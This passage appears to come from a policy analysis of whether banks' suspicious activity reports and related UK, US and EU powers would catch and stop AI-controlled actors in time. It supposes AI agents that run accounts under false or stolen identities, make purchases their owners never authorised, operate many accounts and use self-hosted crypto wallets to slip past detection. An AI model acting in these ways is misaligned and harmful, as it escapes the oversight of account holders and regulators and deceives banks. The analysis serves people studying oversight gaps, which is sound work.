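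Teaching analysts what to look for could matter more than buying better software. If the software raised an alert on every AI-controlled account, the bank would file 20 SARs on them instead of six, because analysts would still close 80 of the 100 alerts. If the software stayed the same and analysts filed on all 30 of its alerts, the bank would file 30. But teaching analysts would be hard, because banks rarely learn which of their suspicions were right.

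Lawful AI agents would add to the false alerts. Suppose two million of the bank's ordinary customers start to use them, and these customers' accounts raise alerts 3% of the time instead of 1%. The total rises from about 100,000 alerts to 140,000. If the bank can't hire 40% more analysts, it will probably loosen its rules to reduce the number of alerts, which will also remove some of the 30 useful ones.

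### When one AI runs many accounts

The example treats each account separately, so it understates the bank's chance of reporting at least one account if the same AI controls many. Each account has a 6% chance of ending up in a SAR. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one report rises quickly with the number of accounts.

| Accounts under one AI | Chance of at least one SAR |
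|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 40 | 92% |

One report can then lead to the rest. The deepfake alert tells banks to look for similar accounts that seem to act together, and FATF adds the use of one device by several supposedly unconnected people. In one case FATF describes, a bank asked a company for photographs of its premises. The bank's software found that the background closely resembled one in a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer, and the bank concluded the company's business was probably fictitious. An AI that produced paperwork for dozens of invented customers might leave similar traces.

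But the calculation assumes that each account gives the bank an independent chance to notice something. If an AI runs 40 accounts in the same way and the first looks ordinary, the other 39 probably do too, and the true chance could be much closer to 6% than to 92%. FATF expects AI to become good at producing payments that resemble normal ones, and warns that detection techniques can quickly go out of date. Having many accounts to check therefore helps a bank most when the AI keeps making the same mistake.

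Accounts at several banks are harder to connect, and few American SARs mention that banks shared information. The Li paper describes a way for banks to search their combined data without showing it to one another:

1. Software matches records that belong to the same customer at different banks, using coded versions of the names.
2. The banks encrypt the matched data with methods that still allow calculations on it.
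3. They search the encrypted data for a pattern, for example a group of accounts that pass money around a circle.
4. They decrypt only the few records that fit the pattern.

This would work well for detecting an AI-controlled network, since the pattern might be visible only across banks. But the paper only surveys what the technology could do, and banks would first have to agree on which patterns to search for. For now, an opinion article in Fortune (2026) says most institutions depend on fragmented data, old monitoring systems and human analysts, while fraud campaigns hit customers of many banks at once. The article argues for a redesign of banks' defences, so it may overstate the problem, but the low rate of sharing in American SARs is consistent with its description.

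Some of the money may not pass through a bank. Mao and colleagues describe agents that control their own cryptocurrency wallets, and no firm has to file a SAR on a wallet it doesn't host. Li and colleagues point out that cryptocurrency payments, like domestic transfers between banks, don't reach the FIU by default. An exchange would see the money only if the AI, or someone it paid, converted it to ordinary currency there. The person converting it might be a genuine customer who had sold the AI computing time.

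## Whether a report on an AI-controlled actor would be acted on in time

Filing a SAR does not by itself stop an AI-controlled actor, which can keep spending until the bank, a court or an investigator steps in. How soon that happens depends on the country, whether anyone complains, and how investigators choose which reports to open.

### The American timetable

Suppose an AI-controlled actor has an account under a false name at a US bank and spends $20,000 a month on computing. The bank must file a SAR within 30 days of first detecting facts that might justify one, or within 60 days if it has no suspect, which may be the case when the name is false. The bank may not detect those facts until long after the first odd payment.

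If the activity continues, the bank may report it again. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) gives a timetable for banks that choose to do so:

| Step | Suspect identified | No suspect identified |
|---|---|---|
| Bank detects the facts | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First SAR | Day 30 | Day 60 |
| End of the next 90 days of activity | Day 120 | Day 150 |
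| SAR on the continuing activity | Day 150 | Day 180 |

The account would spend $20,000 to $40,000 between detection and the first SAR, and a total of $100,000 to $120,000 by the second. FinCEN suggested the 90-day interval in October 2000, and banks came to treat it as a requirement. Because the interval is optional, a bank could file the second SAR earlier or not at all.

Writing the report takes little of this time. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on software that drafts SARs, cites a FinCEN estimate that the final stages of preparing a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes. The rest of the delay probably comes from the queue of alerts, enquiries about the customer and internal approval. A bank must telephone law enforcement about urgent cases, but a bank that had noticed only a doubtful passport would probably follow the ordinary timetable.

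Once the bank files a SAR, there is no deadline for acting on it. A local review team might read it within a month, or a detective might find it four years later. The bank can close the account without waiting for either, which may be the quickest way to stop the spending. But *Fincen is forcing banks to rethink some customer relationships*, an opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks have long treated the SAR as an end point, after which they could keep the customer. Closing the account may also just send the AI to another bank that doesn't know about the first one's suspicions.

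### Where officials can hold the money

British officials can act much faster if the bank asks for a defence against money laundering (DAML) before it makes a payment. The UK Financial Intelligence Unit (UKFIU) took 2.8 days on average to answer these requests in 2024-25, down from 3.11 days in each of the two years before, according to *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026), a summary by the legal regulator CILEx Regulation. If the unit refuses, the Proceeds of Crime Act gives investigators another 31 days, called the moratorium period, during which the bank would risk prosecution if it paid. Courts can extend this period by up to 186 days. Investigators can use the time to obtain an account freezing order, which holds the money for longer.

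According to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report* for 2023-24, the UKFIU refused 1,804 requests where it knew of no existing investigation, and 976 of these led to an order that denied somebody the money. Over two years, investigators needed at least one extension in 182 cases, which together denied suspects about £46.7 million. Officials also granted 906 requests after first refusing them, up from 72 the year before, mainly because investigators were using the moratorium to look further into the case. A refusal could therefore give investigators time to find out who or what controlled an account.

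Only about one SAR in 15 is a request for a defence against money laundering (DAML), and the other 14 don't hold up any payment. In 2024-25 investigators obtained about one order against assets for every 28 DAMLs. Small payments on a customer's account don't need a DAML, so officials are most likely to consider a large transfer.

EU law gives FIUs a similar power. Under the current directive, a firm should not carry out a suspicious transaction until it has reported it and followed any instructions from the FIU, which can suspend the payment. From July 2027, a firm may go ahead if it has heard nothing three working days after reporting. FIUs can use this power quickly, but they seldom do. In 2025, Germany made one suspension for about every 3,500 SARs it received.

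All these powers require a suspicion that money is linked to crime, so they would not apply to the company whose AI designs websites and pays its taxes.

### Fast action starts with a complaint

The United States acts quickly when a victim comes forward. FinCEN's Rapid Response Program tries to recover money that fraudsters have persuaded someone to send abroad. It works like this:

1. The victim, or the victim's bank, complains to law enforcement and gives the date, the amount and the account that received the money.
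2. Law enforcement reviews the complaint and refers it to FinCEN.
3. FinCEN contacts the FIU in the country that received the money and encourages it to stop the payment and send the money back.

In fiscal 2025 law enforcement referred 392 cases to the programme, according to FinCEN. They involved $362.6 million, of which foreign partners froze $182.2 million and returned $95.5 million to victims. About half the frozen money came from business email compromise, in which criminals use fake or hacked emails to get a company to pay them. The programme is most likely to succeed if law enforcement is notified within 72 hours of the payment, according to a fact sheet (FinCEN, 2026). The ordinary deadline for filing a SAR is 30 days.

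The FBI has a similar process for domestic payments. IC3's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes a team, set up in February 2018, that notifies the bank that received the money and asks it to freeze the account.

Half is a much better result than SARs achieve, but the comparison overstates the programme's advantage because law enforcement picks the cases. The average referral involved about $925,000, so these were large frauds that someone had noticed. Still, the programme shows that authorities can move within days when a victim identifies the account and reports the money stolen.

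An AI-controlled actor may have no such victim. If the florist's assistant buys computing she never asked for, she can complain, but the cloud company is a genuine business that supplied what the assistant ordered. Her quickest remedy is to cut off the assistant's access. If an AI tricks people into sending money to an account under a false name, they can complain as they would about any other fraud, and the bank may freeze the account within days without anyone realising that an AI ran it.

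An AI that earns its money would draw fewer complaints. Customers who got the websites they paid for would have nothing to report, and neither would a cloud company that is paid on time. If the AI uses a stolen identity, the victim might complain, but perhaps not until a tax bill or a debt collector's letter arrives. Any harm might come from how the AI uses the computing power it buys, and the people harmed wouldn't know which bank account paid for it.

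### How many reports it would take

Without a complaint, someone has to pick the SAR out of the database. If each report has a chance *p* that an investigator follows it up, and the chances are independent, the probability that investigators follow up at least one of *n* reports is:

*1 − (1 − p)^n*

| Chance per report | 1 report | 20 reports | 100 reports | Reports needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
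| 10% | 10% | 88% | over 99.9% | 7 |
| 1% | 1% | 18% | 63% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 693 |

Published conversion rates run from 0.006% to about 10%, so the top row is optimistic. British figures give a rough upper limit on the share of SARs that officials routinely read. In 2023-24, UKFIU staff received 872,048 SARs and read and triaged fewer than 61,000 of them for significant intelligence. That is about 7% at most, and reading a report is only the first step towards following it up.

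At the hypothetical bank with 10 million accounts, 100 AI-controlled accounts led to six SARs. If investigators had a 1% chance of following up each one, the chance that they would follow up at least one would be about 6%. If they had a 10% chance of following up each one, the chance of at least one follow-up would be 47%.

These are also the chances that anyone ever follows up, however late. Suppose each report has a 10% chance of follow-up, spread evenly over the five years after filing. Investigators then have a 0.5% chance of acting on a given report in the first three months. For 20 reports, the chance that they act on at least one in that time is under 10%, compared with 88% over the full five years. A detective who finds the reports in the fourth year may still learn a lot about the network, but the AI will already have spent the money.

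### Why the reports would succeed or fail together

The formula assumes that investigators choose reports at random, but they choose by name, subject and search term. Twenty reports of a kind nobody is looking for may therefore have no better chance of being chosen than one.

Suppose investigators are interested in one in five kinds of activity, and follow up half the reports on those kinds and none of the others. An average report then has a 10% chance of being followed up. If an AI's activity leads to 20 reports of the same kind, there is only about a 20% chance that investigators follow up any of them, because there is only a 20% chance that they are interested in that kind. Another 80 reports of that kind would hardly raise the chance.

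US law requires the Treasury to publish national priorities for fighting illicit finance and to update them at least every four years. The June 2021 list has eight priorities, none of them about AI-controlled actors: corruption, cybercrime, terrorist financing, fraud, transnational criminal organisations, drug trafficking organisations, human trafficking and smuggling, and proliferation financing (money for weapons of mass destruction), according to Sanction Scanner's *FinCEN's National AML/CFT Priorities*, a software vendor's guide. FinCEN (2026) was still citing the 2021 list in its proposed programme rule in April 2026.

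The omission could soon matter more inside banks. Morrison Foerster explains that the proposed rule and the Federal Reserve's matching version would require banks to build the priorities into their risk assessments and allocate resources by risk. Banks would then have a reason to spend less time on activity that fits none of the priorities.

British priorities are similar. The National Crime Agency's *NECC Annual Report 2025-2026*, on the work of the UK's National Economic Crime Centre, puts fraud and illicit finance first. It mentions AI as a tool criminals use to automate their work and create false identities. FinCEN's *Alerts/Advisories/Notices/Bulletins/Fact Sheets* lists one alert on deepfakes and none on AI-controlled actors up to September 2025.

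An AI that commits fraud or hacks into accounts would still fall under two of the American priorities, and investigators could catch it while looking for human criminals. Multiple reports on the same actor also help once somebody opens the first, because a search can then bring up the others. Reports about odd but apparently harmless accounts are the least likely to attract attention.

### What could raise the odds

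FinCEN often asks banks to put a specific phrase in SARs on a particular subject, as it did for deepfakes. In a July 2026 alert on student aid fraud, FinCEN (2026) asked for "FIN-2026-FSAFRAUD" in both the narrative and a field for notes to FinCEN. An investigator can search for the phrase to find every report that includes it, without knowing any names.

A search term for suspected AI-controlled accounts could make reports about them much easier to find. The invented bank files about 5,000 SARs on ordinary accounts and six on AI-controlled ones. Suppose its analysts put the term on four of the six and wrongly put it on 1% of the others. An investigator who searches for it gets 54 reports, and about one in 14 concerns an AI-controlled account, compared with one in 830 among all the bank's reports. If analysts wrongly used the term on 10% of ordinary reports, perhaps because so many customers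 had lawful AI agents, the share would fall to one in 126. The search would also miss any report whose author didn't suspect AI.

Under section 314(a) of the USA PATRIOT Act, law enforcement agencies can ask banks, through FinCEN, whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. In fiscal 2025, 114 agencies made such requests, which went to 13,887 institutions and produced about nine positive responses per subject. If investigators knew one false name that an AI had used, a request could quickly show them where else it banked under that name. Fourteen of the 37 cases nominated for FinCEN's awards used the procedure.

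But the requests cover only terrorism and money laundering, and an unexplained AI with lawful earnings would fit neither category.

Registered banks can also share information with each other under section 314(b), without waiting for officials. In June 2026 the U.S. Treasury announced guidance that such sharing covers suspected fraud as well as money laundering. Its examples of what banks may share include internet addresses, logins from distant places, and several accounts with similar identifying details. This information would help connect accounts that one AI runs at different banks.

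The legal protection for banks that share fraud data is less certain than the guidance suggests. Daniel Stipano, a former official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, warns in American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* that the law's safe harbour covers laundering, not fraud, and that no court has tested it. Banks also use the data-sharing procedure unevenly. Only about 1,690 institutions, fewer than one in four of those registered, mentioned it in a SAR in fiscal 2025.

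An AI's developer or cloud host may know things that a bank can't see. The developer might discover that someone has copied its model, and the cloud host can tell which customer rents the machines and how that customer pays. If either company told the police about a payment account, investigators would have somewhere to start, as they do after a fraud victim's complaint.

Neither kind of company appears on FinCEN's list of firms that must file SARs, so a tip would be voluntary unless some other law required it. Cloud companies can't join section 314(b) sharing either, because it is open only to financial institutions and their associations. The UK is piloting an Online Crime Centre through which technology, telecoms and financial companies will share data with the authorities and one another. The National Crime Agency expects the centre to be fully operational in 2027-28. The centre is meant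 to stop fraud, but companies could also use it to share warnings about an AI's payments.

FinCEN and the Treasury have so far presented the search terms and sharing rules as measures against human criminals, so applying them to AI-controlled actors would extend their use. The closest published proposal, made in the trade press, is that banks should link every AI agent to a verified customer. This would help investigators find a responsible person but wouldn't ensure that they read the report.

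### Whom to name, freeze and charge

A SAR needs a subject, and a bank would name whoever appears to own the account. In the three examples, that would be the florist whose assistant misused her money, a false or stolen identity, and the man who registered the website company and took no further part. The bank can describe the software in the narrative, but a search by person or company won't find that description, so investigators would need to know what words to search for.

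On an ordinary reading, the rules for sharing information between banks don't cover AI systems either. Section 314(b) lets banks exchange information "regarding individuals, entities, organizations, and countries", according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026). Banks could still share what they know about the account's nominal owner, which may be enough.

Investigators may find it harder to identify the person behind a company now that most US companies no longer report their owners to the government. *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements* (Sanneh, 2026) discusses this change alongside the planned changes to banks' own checks. If banks ask about ownership less often, their records may still name someone who sold the company or died years earlier.

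Freezing the money is easier than charging anyone, because the order applies to an account rather than a person. A British court can freeze an account if there are reasonable grounds to suspect that the money comes from unlawful conduct or is intended for it. Investigators who found a false passport could reasonably suspect a human fraudster and get the order. Keeping the money permanently could be harder, because they would have to show that it came from a crime or was meant for one, and a crime such as fraud normally requires a dishonest person. It is unclear whether the court could order forfeiture if the evidence showed that no person had meant to deceive anyone.

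FinCEN can also act without identifying the person behind an account. It can restrict US firms' dealings with a foreign institution that it considers a major laundering concern, as it did with three Mexican financial firms in June 2025. If one foreign exchange handled much of an AI's money, such a restriction could cut off that money, but it would also affect the exchange's honest customers.

Criminal charges would depend on what the people around the AI knew:

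- Someone who lent an account to the AI could face a laundering charge if they knew or suspected that the money was criminal.
- An operator who set the AI to commit fraud would be in much the same position as any other fraudster, since the AI would be a tool.
- An operator who had no part in the fraud, but found out about it and kept the proceeds, could be guilty in the UK of acquiring or using criminal property.
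- A developer whose model someone else copied would usually be a victim or a witness, though regulators might ask whether its security was adequate.

If nobody knew about the activity, there may be nobody to charge with a crime that requires knowledge or intent. A prosecutor looking for a conviction might then set the case aside, and a good report on an AI-controlled actor could lead to no enforcement, like many other SARs. Investigators could still ask the bank to close the account and the cloud company to shut down the machines. They would have to avoid revealing the SAR, which they could do by first obtaining the underlying bank records.
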